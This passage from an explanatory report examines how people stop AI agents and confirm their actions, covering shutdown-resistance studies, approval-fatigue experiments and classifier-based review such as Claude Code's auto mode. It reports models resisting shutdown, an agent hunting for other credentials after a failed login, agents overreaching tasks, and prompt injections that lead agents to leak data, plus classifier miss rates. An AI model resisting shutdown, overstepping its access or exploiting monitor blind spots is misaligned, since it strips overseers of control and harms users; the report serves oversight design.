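Thorstad treats a study by Schlatter and colleagues as the most comprehensive evidence. They gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and announced partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Without an instruction to accept shutdown, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When the models were told to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when also told to comply even if this interfered with its task, and in 2% when told that shutdown took priority over everything else.

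The models had conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, tried clearer wording on three leading models. According to Thorstad, resistance disappeared once the instructions explained how to comply, by continuing to ask for the next problem. It also disappeared when the models learned that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them. A model trying to preserve itself would presumably have resisted replacement more strongly, so this result favours unclear instructions as the explanation.

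Ambiguous instructions don't fully explain the behavior of Grok 4, which resisted in about two-thirds of runs even after an instruction that seems quite clear. But the study used one artificial task in which continuing did no harm, and the three models that resisted most all date from 2025. It is therefore weak evidence about what a newer model would do if continuing meant sending confidential files to a stranger.

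For someone who needs to stop an agent, why it fails to stop may matter less than how much its response depends on the wording of the instruction. If Alvarez sees the wrong file going out, he or she will probably just write "stop", without explaining how to comply or whether this overrides earlier instructions. An agent that carries on because it misunderstood will still send the next file.

### Stopping an agent without its cooperation

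Many authors conclude that a stop shouldn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Perez sees real engineering progress on the problem of agents resisting a stop, but no robust solution yet, and proposes a legal duty to maintain the capacity to stop an agent wherever a stop can take effect. For the firm in the example, this means the stop button should work without any input from the model. The agent's account must not have permission to change the harness, the authorization server or the settings that restart either of them, because otherwise the stop would still depend on the agent's restraint.

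Building an agent to accept being stopped doesn't ensure that anyone will stop it. Thornley points out that a capable agent could hide behaviour it expects people to dislike, or use misleading arguments to talk them out of a shutdown. In both cases an external switch would still work, but nobody would use it. This is another reason to check the agent's account of its actions against a record it didn't write.

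Stopping an agent in an orderly way can also require information that only the agent has. The harness can list queued emails and scheduled jobs, but it may have no record of which of 200 half-edited documents are safe to use. If the agent refuses to identify them or gives a false account, someone has to check them all. Training an agent to accept interruption is therefore useful even when the firm can shut it down by force, because a cooperative agent can save its progress and hand over unfinished work.

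The firm can test that cooperation in its stop drills by having someone type a short, unexplained "stop" mid-task, before they use the external control. It should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, because the models in Schlatter and colleagues' study responded very differently to the same instruction. If the agent ignores the message, the firm has to rely on the external control, which it still needs even if the agent complies, because a drill with dummy files can't show what the agent would do in every real task.

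## Do people catch dangerous actions when asked to confirm them?

Unlike a typed "stop", confirmation works without the agent's cooperation. If the harness enforces the firm's rule, it holds the email until Alvarez answers, whatever the model would have done. But the safeguard then depends on Alvarez noticing when a request is wrong.

### Why ask a person at all

A person often knows things the agent doesn't. Alvarez may know that the outside lawyer changed firms last week or that two clients share a surname, and these facts may not be in any file the agent can read. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked why they step in during a run. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%).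 Only 34% stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky command. People seem to contribute mainly their knowledge of what they wanted, which is hard to write down in advance.

Confirmation also comes before the harm, whereas a log or a stop button can't undo an email that has already been sent. It also makes someone answerable. In Shavit and colleagues' story of the baking assistant that bought a plane ticket, everyone involved could blame somebody else. An approval with Alvarez's name on it appears to settle who made the decision.

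These arguments assume that the person considers each request and would recognise a bad one.

### One dangerous command per session

Before Anthropic made an automated check the default in Claude Code, it tested whether people catch dangerous actions when asked to confirm them. The check, called auto mode, is a classifier that blocks tool calls that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment, which involved 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor.

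The testers did coding work in an environment created only for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with the classifier's decisions on the same commands.

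The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
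| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both a person and a classifier to approve each command before it runs would have stopped 943 commands in this experiment, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. That gain of 0.6 percentage points would have required people to answer every prompt in 1,053 sessions.

The testers and the classifier also tended to miss the same commands, presumably because some of them looked harmless to both. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, but they refused only 6.

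The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same throughout a session.

### Fatigue and automation bias

This decline looks like *approval fatigue*, in which people become less attentive as they answer more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such fatigue as a result of making users click "approve" repeatedly. The evidence for fatigue here is imperfect because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start.

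Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough scrutiny, could affect a reviewer from the first prompt. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects this bias with what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a machine takes over more work, its operator gets less practice and is less prepared to step in when it fails. An agent that is nearly always right also gives its user little reason to keep checking.

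*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory study in which 36 programmers each had a coding agent write six short Python functions. Two of the six contained a bug that the automatic checks did not catch, and the researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 bugs. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking reviewers whether they checked carefully is therefore a poor way to tell whether they would have caught a mistake.

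Seeing an agent fail may make people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden bugs that came immediately after a task in which the agent had obviously failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These samples are small, and overall, programmers caught hidden bugs about equally often before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%).

Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to make developers review actions more closely either. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%)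 than those who had not (43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents. The survey relied on self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent all developers, but it gives firms little reason to expect that an annual security talk will fix the problem.

In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues gave 303 people tasks to do with secretly compromised agents. For example, one agent screened job applicants and followed instructions hidden in a CV. Of the participants who saw only a general warning at the start, 8.6% noticed anything unusual. An alert that interrupted their work when the agent's output looked suspicious raised this to 25%. Technical professionals did no better than other participants. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so the percentages may not be exact, but most people missed the attack even with the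 interrupting alert.

### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Anthropic also published data on how people use Claude Code. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which let an agent do almost anything on a computer.

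Anthropic reads the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex. We can't tell this from the approval rate alone, though it may be true. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refuses only that request approves 99.9%, while a reviewer who refuses 3% of requests at random approves 97% and catches only about 3% of the dangerous ones. The approval rate mostly depends on how many requests deserve a refusal, and Anthropic says that most requests are probably safe and routine.

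The 39% figure for rejected plans is hard to interpret for a similar reason. A user can reject a plan because it would delete the wrong database or because they want a different web page layout. The figure suggests that users read plans, but it doesn't show that they find more of the dangers in them.

The figures on bypassed prompts are more worrying, because users can't catch a dangerous action if no prompt appears. Some of those sessions may run in a sandbox where the agent can do little harm. About half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version have also written rules that let some shell commands run without confirmation. Many of these rules allow any command that starts with the name of a programming language such as Python, which in practice permits nearly everything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

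In a small study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" to get rid of prompts, and only 3 said they read prompts carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and they warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. If a harness turned ten quick approvals into a standing permission, that permission could be based on answers the user gave carelessly.

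### How far Anthropic's result carries over

Anthropic sells the product that did best in the company's own comparison. This is a reason to look carefully at how the company ran the test, but not to dismiss the results.

The testers had no stake in the code. In a disposable environment, approving a destructive command may not be a mistake, because there is nothing valuable to destroy. A developer whose own work is on the disk would probably look harder. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, and the command was clearly dangerous, so in some ways their job was easier than real reviewing. A personal stake could plausibly double or triple the human rate, but it seems less likely to raise it more than sixfold, as it would have to do to match the classifier's.

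The catch rates also leave out false alarms. A classifier that blocked every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones but would be unusable. Anthropic doesn't report how often the classifier or the testers refused harmless commands in this experiment. It does report that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included at least one block, but not how many of those blocks were justified. The 89% also may not apply to other kinds of action, since Anthropic has reported elsewhere that the classifier missed 17% of real cases in which an agent overstepped its task, according to *Shall We Approve?* (2026).

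The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, limited to users who had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded the harm in each session. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

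This comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the work they did. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose, for illustration, that the safety systems flagged 1 in 1,000 manual sessions and 3 in 1,000 auto-mode sessions. Then serious unrequested harm would have turned up in 63 of every million manual sessions and 72 of every million auto-mode sessions, and manual approval would look slightly better. Without the real flagging rates, readers can't tell which mode had less harm overall.

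The software developer Simon Willison accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that confirmation fatigue is real and that constant prompts will not keep people safe. But he points out that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims, particularly about attacks that use instructions hidden in web pages or software packages.

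Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have repeated the experiment with the swapped command. The closest independent comparison, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), found rather different results. In it, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, one relied on a model to review them, and one wrote rules in advance, such as "ask me before spending money".

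The group that wrote rules did worst, blocking 20.1 percentage points fewer of the overreaching actions than the people who approved each action and 14.5 points fewer than the model. Yan's other figures imply that the rule-writers blocked about 40%, so the people approving each action blocked about 60% and the model about 54%. The gap of roughly six points between people and the model could be due to chance, but people didn't trail the model here as they did in Anthropic's study.

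Several differences could explain this. Yan's participants answered only 18 prompts, so they had little time to tire. More than a third of the actions they saw were overreaching, which soon gave them reason to be suspicious, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones. Yan also used a different automated reviewer and everyday actions such as sending a message, which are easier to understand than a shell command. Neither experiment can show which of these differences matters most.

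The emails Alvarez approves have named recipients and are as easy to understand as Yan's actions. But if the agent drafts a bad email only once in several hundred requests, Alvarez will spend most of the year approving good ones, much as Anthropic's testers did for most of a session.

### When the prompt leaves out what matters

Some dangerous requests look harmless even to an alert reviewer. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and this tool, and the file name is unremarkable. The request is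 wrong only because the agent copied the raw rows into the file several steps earlier.

To find out how much the prompt matters, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 volunteers and had each make 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. Four groups of 20 saw different prompts:

| What the prompt contained | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
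| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact arguments of the call | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Arguments, the user's original restriction and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

In the last version, the prompt stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer those rows to the auditor. The reviewer had to decide whether this broke the restriction.

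Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The final drop, from 33% to 24%, could be chance, because the adjusted estimate ranges from a reduction of about 20 percentage points to an increase of about 4. The summary made no difference for violations that spanned several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 with either the log or the summary. The analysis was not preregistered, and real users would meet far fewer unsafe requests than the participants did.

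Prompts with a summary work better than short ones, but they take longer to answer and lead to more wrong refusals. Someone who answers 100 requests a day would spend about 55 minutes on them instead of 27, and would wrongly refuse about 14 harmless requests instead of 8. The extra time and refusals may be justified for an email to the other side in a lawsuit, but hardly for reading a calendar.

Human oversight can also help when an agent faces a confusing situation. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people dealt with manipulative website designs, both on their own and while overseeing recordings of an agent. Hossain and colleagues report that overseeing the agent helped people avoid the manipulation but narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

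### Planted errors and other remedies

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers and employers should actively maintain a reviewer's attention. Among other things, they propose planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. Anthropic's experiment did this once on a large scale, and a firm can run its own.

The document agent's harness could occasionally show Alvarez a test request to send a client's file to a stranger. Whatever Alvarez answered, the harness would send nothing and the authorization server would issue no grant. The log would mark the request as a test so that an auditor wouldn't mistake it for a real attempt. Afterwards, the harness would tell Alvarez that the request had been a test.

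A firm needs quite a few tests to estimate reliably how often a reviewer catches errors. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. If the reviewer checks 50 requests a day and one in every 50 contains a planted error, collecting those 20 results would take four working weeks. Combining results from several reviewers is faster but hides differences between them.

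The planted errors also have to resemble the mistakes the firm is worried about. If they all involve absurd recipients, a high score doesn't show whether reviewers would catch a wrong attachment going to the right lawyer. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to do well on the measure rather than the job. A sensible firm would tell staff that tests occur, and respond to a missed error with a break or training instead of a mark on a performance review.

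Another proposal is that the person who approves an action shouldn't benefit from it. Alvarez wants the summary to go out before lunch and so has a reason to say yes. A colleague has no such reason but is less likely to know that the lawyer has changed firms, which weakens the main argument for asking a person. As a compromise, Alvarez could confirm that the email matches the task while the colleague checks only the recipient and the attachment, but then every email takes up two people's time.

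Mitchell and colleagues also suggest having people record their own view before they see the agent's. Alvarez could type the lawyer's address when assigning the task, and the harness could compare it with the address in the agent's request. This would catch a wrong recipient even on Alvarez's hundredth request of the day, but it would not catch a wrong attachment.

The paper also suggests breaks, rotating reviewers between tasks, regular practice at doing the work without an agent, and watching for approvals that get faster while the requests get more complicated. Most of these ideas come from research on other kinds of automation, and the paper doesn't test them on people who supervise agents. Anthropic's figures suggest that breaks alone would not be enough, because even a break that fully restored a reviewer's attention would presumably only return the catch rate to its early level of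 17%.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that adapting to agents is different from learning how far to trust search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks for authority to act, often in the middle of a plan that the user has to keep in mind. Anthropic's usage data shows that users are adapting, but often by writing rules that stop the prompts from appearing.

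Bad approvals may also make agents worse, because developers often use people's reactions to train and evaluate their models. If a tired reviewer approves whatever sounds confident, and a developer counts the approval as success, training may favour agents whose requests are easy to approve without checking. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possibility and don't claim to have observed it in a deployed agent.

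### Who is responsible for an approved mistake?

Approval can put the blame for an action on a person who had no real chance of judging it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that users now bear almost all the burden of oversight, though they mostly lack the tools for it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and attributes 105 of them partly to user review. In 80, the user had switched to approving everything automatically, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in that script.

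In Yan's experiment, the people who had written rules let 148 overreaching actions through, and had approved 133 of them when asked. A log would therefore show that they authorised nine out of ten. Some may not have minded these actions, even though they went beyond the task. But a company that wanted to avoid paying for the damage could point to the 133 approvals, whether or not the people who gave them had understood what they were allowing.

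A person's approval doesn't have to relieve everyone else of responsibility. Under the kind of shared baseline that Shavit and colleagues wanted, a developer who hides an action's effects behind a file name falls short, as does an employer who gives one person 300 requests a day. Hossain and colleagues' results also suggest that better prompts can put people in a fairer position to judge. Replacing the person with a classifier still leaves the question of blame, because somebody chose to rely on the classifier, and it can't compensate anyone for the 11% of dangerous commands it let through. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to production systems.

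This reply is convincing only if the firm can later show what the reviewer saw. Besides Alvarez's name and the time, the log should include the text of the prompt, how long Alvarez took to answer, and how many requests had come before it that day. Some of the blame is fairly Alvarez's if the prompt clearly displayed the wrong recipient and Alvarez approved it within a second, as the third request of the morning. But if it displayed only `report.csv` and was the ninetieth request of the day, the firm would be blaming Alvarez for a flaw in its own design.

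## Which actions should need confirmation, and who should decide?

If reviewers become less careful as they answer more requests, each confirmation a firm adds can make the others less reliable. The firm therefore has to choose which actions justify a confirmation and whether a person must give it.

### What makes an action critical

The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion article by Wei You Pan of the software company MongoDB, lists four factors: customer impact, value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty. Guidance on agents often uses similar criteria:

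- **Reversibility.** Somebody can move a misfiled document back in a minute, but nobody can unsend an email.
- **Size of harm.** Sending one client's file to another client could cost the firm far more than sending a meeting invitation to the wrong person.
- **Effects outside the system.** A bad edit in the matter folder stays within the firm, while an email reaches people and computers that the firm doesn't control.
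- **Uncertainty.** Anthropic describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Cancelling a job is routine, but here the agent was guessing which one the user meant.

No single criterion is enough. If the firm required confirmation for everything irreversible, Alvarez would have to approve every email. A change to 10,000 database rows may be fully reversible from a backup, but the firm could still lose a day's work.

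People can also apply the same criteria differently. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had three reviewers, simulated by language models, classify 125 actions by a coding agent as safe, needing approval or prohibited. The "cautious" reviewer called 45 of them safe and the "pragmatic" one 87. Overall agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Because the reviewers were simulated, these results don't measure how much people disagree. Still, a firm should set its own tolerance for risk rather than leave it to whoever is on duty.

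### Four ways to select actions

A *fixed list* names the actions that always need approval, such as payments and deletions. Enforcing it requires no judgment, so the harness can do it, and an auditor can later check whether it did. But an action's type is a poor guide to its harm. One of Turan's test cases is `rm -rf node_modules`, which deletes a whole folder without asking, but the folder contains only packages that a developer can download again. Anthropic points out that uploading the same code can be routine or a leak, depending on whether the destination is private or public.

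*Permission rules* add conditions. For example, a rule can allow uploads to the firm's own storage but require approval for uploads anywhere else. Whoever writes the rules has to foresee the right conditions, though, and in Yan's experiment the people who wrote rules stopped fewer overreaching actions than those who approved each action.

Rules can also miss a series of steps that each look harmless. If a firm requires approval for payments above $1,000, an agent can settle a $9,600 invoice in twelve instalments of $800 without triggering a prompt. A daily limit for each supplier would catch this, but only because payments can be added up. In Hossain and colleagues' invoice example, the agent copied confidential rows into a file and later sent the file to an approved recipient. A rule would have to track where the data came from to catch that.

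The *agent's own judgement* is a third option. The agent can ask when it notices something no rule covers, such as two lawyers with the same surname. But an agent that has misunderstood its task may see no reason to ask. In another incident from Anthropic, an agent's login failed and it began searching the computer for other credentials instead of asking for permission. Instructions hidden in a document could also stop an agent from asking. The agent's judgement is therefore useful for adding confirmations, but the agent shouldn't be able to remove the ones the firm requires.

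In *automated review*, a classifier or second model allows or blocks each action. It can take context into account and doesn't get tired, but it can misjudge what the user has authorised.

### When a prompt is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows how these criteria fit together. Asking a person is worthwhile if

p × L × d > c

Here *p* is the chance that the action is harmful, *L* is the loss if it goes ahead, *d* is the chance that the person detects the problem, and *c* is the cost of asking. Uncertainty raises *p*, and effects outside the firm tend to raise *L*. A reversible action has a lower *L* because the firm loses only what the repair costs.

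Suppose an action has a 0.1% chance of causing a $10,000 loss, for an expected loss of $10. A confirmation prompt would prevent $1.70 of that at the 17% detection rate Anthropic's testers had early in a session, and $0.50 at their later rate of 5%. If answering the prompt takes 30 seconds of somebody's time at $90 an hour, it costs $0.75, so the prompt is worth using early in the session but not late. The break-even detection rate is 7.5%.

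No firm knows *p* this precisely. If the true chance of harm were 0.3%, even the late prompt would be worth $1.50. The calculation is more useful when the possible loss is clearly large or small. The late prompt is worth $50 when the possible loss is $1 million, and even the early one is worth less than nine cents when it is $500.

If a classifier already checks the action, *d* should include only the problems that the classifier misses and the person catches. In Anthropic's test, this happened with 6 of 1,053 commands. At that rate, the prompt in the example prevents about six cents of expected loss, and the possible loss would have to exceed about $130,000 to justify asking. Alvarez, who knows the case, would probably catch more of these problems than a hired tester.

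The cost *c* should also include the time the agent spends waiting and the harmless actions that people wrongly refuse. Each prompt may also leave the reviewer less attentive for the next one, which is harder to estimate.

### A model of limited attention

Turan's paper models that last cost. Turan labelled the 125 actions by hand as safe (42), needing approval (52) or prohibited (31). Fixed rules scored the risk of clear cases, and a language model scored the rest. The system then asked a reviewer about every action that scored at or above a chosen threshold.

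Turan first assumed that the reviewer never makes a mistake. The penalty was 1 point for asking about a safe action, 5 for allowing an action that needed approval, and 50 for allowing a prohibited one. Under these penalties, the best policy was to ask about almost everything. The scores separated safe and dangerous actions so poorly that the system could catch every dangerous action only by also flagging nearly every safe one.

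Turan then gave the simulated reviewer a limited capacity, *C*. The chance of catching a dangerous action after ℓ requests is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th request, half of the dangerous actions at the 50th, and only 20% from the 65th onwards. Asking about everything is then no longer the safest policy:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the system asks about everything |
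|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about real people. The percentages also aren't targets for a deployed agent, because two-thirds of the test actions counted as dangerous, whereas most actions in ordinary work are harmless. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfectly accurate and never recovers from fatigue, while Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early on.

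Asking about fewer actions can catch more dangerous ones even with much weaker reviewers, but only if the system selects the actions well. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a day, ten of them dangerous, and a reviewer catches 17% of the dangerous ones in the first 50 requests and 5% after that. If the firm asks about all 200 in random order, the reviewer catches 0.8 dangerous actions on average. If it asks about only the 50 that look riskiest and these include eight of the ten, the average rises to 1.36. If they include only four, it falls to 0.68. In this example, asking about only a quarter of the actions helps if that quarter includes at least half of the dangerous ones.

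Fatigue is also a security problem, since an attacker could try to wear reviewers down. In Turan's simulation, a system that required confirmation for fewer routine actions resisted such attacks for longer, though not indefinitely.

### Plans, batches and single actions

One request can cover several actions, so a firm can ask less often without giving up review.

Asking the user to approve a whole plan is a good way to catch misunderstandings, which were the most common reason for stepping in among the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey. Alvarez, for example, can quickly see from the plan that the agent is going to summarise the wrong case. But the agent writes the plan before doing the work, so a step like "Email the summary to the outside lawyer" can't identify the exact file, which doesn't exist yet. Approving a plan therefore shouldn't authorise a critical action whose details the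 plan doesn't specify.

A *scoped batch* is a fixed list of actions approved together. Zhao and colleagues recommend that people approve batches through the authorization server instead of confirming each action in the agent's own interface. If twelve finished documents must go to one lawyer, a single grant can list the recipient and all twelve hashes. Twelve separate requests at 33 seconds each would take Alvarez more than six minutes. A thirteenth document would need a new grant, whereas permission to send "anything in this folder" would cover files nobody has reviewed. The main weakness is that Alvarez may skim the list and miss a document that doesn't belong.

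It is best to require approval for individual actions only when one wrong detail could cause a large, irreversible loss, such as in a payment to a new supplier. The request should show the action's exact arguments, where the data came from, any restriction the user has set, and what will happen if the person approves.

A fuller prompt can be worth the extra reading time. In Hossain and colleagues' study, replacing a short description with the full facts and their consequence raised refusals of unsafe requests from 45% to 76%. The fuller prompt added 17 seconds to the median decision, which costs about 43 cents at $90 an hour. With the $10 expected loss from the earlier example, the increase in refusals is worth $3.10, and a fifth of that increase would still cover the cost of the reading time. However, people also wrongly refused more harmless requests.

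A confirmation request can also offer choices other than yes or no. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a person approve, edit or reject a tool call. If the agent has attached the right document but entered the wrong email address, Alvarez can correct the address without making the agent start again.

### Confirmations and grants

The constructed email `tx-23`, which carried an attachment to `press@example.net`, shows why it matters exactly what a person has approved. The email had a chat confirmation but no grant.

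According to Zhao and colleagues, the log entry shows only that the chat interface recorded a confirmation under Alvarez's account, not what Alvarez saw. The entry would be the same if the agent asked, "Shall I send the summary?", and Alvarez assumed it was going to the outside lawyer. It would also be the same if the agent changed the recipient after Alvarez clicked, or if a bug recorded a confirmation when nobody clicked.

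A grant bound to exact arguments prevents most of this. Alvarez signs in to the authorization server, which displays the recipient and the attachment and records the approval itself. The mail gateway then computes the hash of the file the agent is trying to send and looks for a grant with the same hash and recipient. If the agent has swapped the file or changed the address, no grant matches and the gateway blocks the email. In the constructed case, the gateway only logged deliveries, so `tx-23` went out. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the gateway check the grant before delivering.

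The draft AI Identity Management System standard takes the same position. It states that confirmations in a local interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and that the authorization server must back them with a grant. Zhao and colleagues extend their proof about self-written logs to approvals, showing that records written only by the audited party can't establish that a person approved every action.

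A grant still can't show that Alvarez understood the request. If the server displays the wrong document and Alvarez approves it without opening it, the hash matches and the grant is valid.

### How Claude Code reviews actions automatically

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most confirmations with the following sequence:

1. The harness applies the explicit rules. Anthropic's documentation states that a "deny" rule blocks an action in every mode. An "ask" rule still sends the action to a person.
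2. Actions that change nothing, such as reading or searching files, go straight through. So do actions covered by narrow "allow" rules, but auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to permit almost any code.
3. Edits inside the project folder also go through, because the developer can review and undo them with version control.
4. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and the creation of subagents. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking.
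5. If the first stage flags the action, a second stage considers the same material again and reasons in writing before deciding.
6. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If it is running without a user interface, it ends the process.

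The classifier applies more than twenty default rules, which cover actions such as destroying data, disabling logs and bypassing review on shared systems. It then checks for exceptions and for evidence that the user authorised the specific action. A request to "clean up old branches", for example, doesn't authorise deleting a batch of branches (separate lines of work on the code) from a shared server.

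The classifier is also designed never to approve certain actions, called *hard denies*, even at the user's request. These include sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To take one of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. An organisation can also add its own prohibitions.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This prevents the agent from arguing for approval and keeps hostile text on a web page from reaching the classifier directly. But if the agent tries to delete job `abc123`, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that name in a search result or made it up. A separate check scans tool results for hidden instructions and warns the agent about them.

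Anthropic published these error rates when it introduced the system:

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overreaching actions allowed (52 real cases) | Data leaks allowed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but roughly triples the misses. A firm that cares more about leaks than delays might reasonably prefer the first stage alone. The 17% is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

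In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. In one case, a user had asked for a proposed code change to be cleaned up, but had not mentioned overwriting the shared project's history. Like the chat confirmation for `tx-23`, the request was too vague to cover the action that followed.

Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. In a two-week project with the safety company Apollo Research, the share of simulated attacks that it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that the 7% isn't an estimate for ordinary use, because the attacks were designed to find weaknesses. In October 2026, the company announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps. Its published test data covers only Claude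 Code, so the data is weak evidence about an agent that sends legal documents.

### Designs from other vendors

OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature. Most actions run inside a sandbox without approval, and a separate agent decides whether to approve those that would cross the sandbox's boundary. OpenAI reports that this reviewer approves around 99% of them, and that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode. As with human approval rates, the 99% doesn't measure how many dangerous actions the reviewer catches.

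OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes a reviewer that sees tool results as well as the messages and calls, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer may therefore be able to trace where a job name came from, but it can also be exposed to hostile text in those results. OpenAI reports that after a block, Codex finds an acceptable alternative in more than half of cases. Codex stops after three blocks in a row or ten within a recent window.

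Anthropic commissioned a comparison from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios with hidden instructions ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% of attacks succeeded with automated review and 19.03% with full access and no review.

We can learn little about Claude Code's classifier from these numbers, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models even without it. They are better evidence that a reviewer can help a more vulnerable model, since attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded less than a third as often with review. Anthropic notes that the test left out the safeguards in both companies' own browser tools, and that OpenAI had since released a new version of its reviewer.

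Other products leave the decision with a person, and so depend on that person's attention. Amazon's Bedrock Agents offers a simple confirmation and an option called return of control, which lets a person change the details of an action or add information before it goes ahead. Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites, asks for confirmation before taking actions with real-world consequences and refuses some high-risk tasks. On sensitive sites such as email, it requires the user to watch, which relies more on the user interrupting than on the user confirming.

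### What waiting and staffing cost

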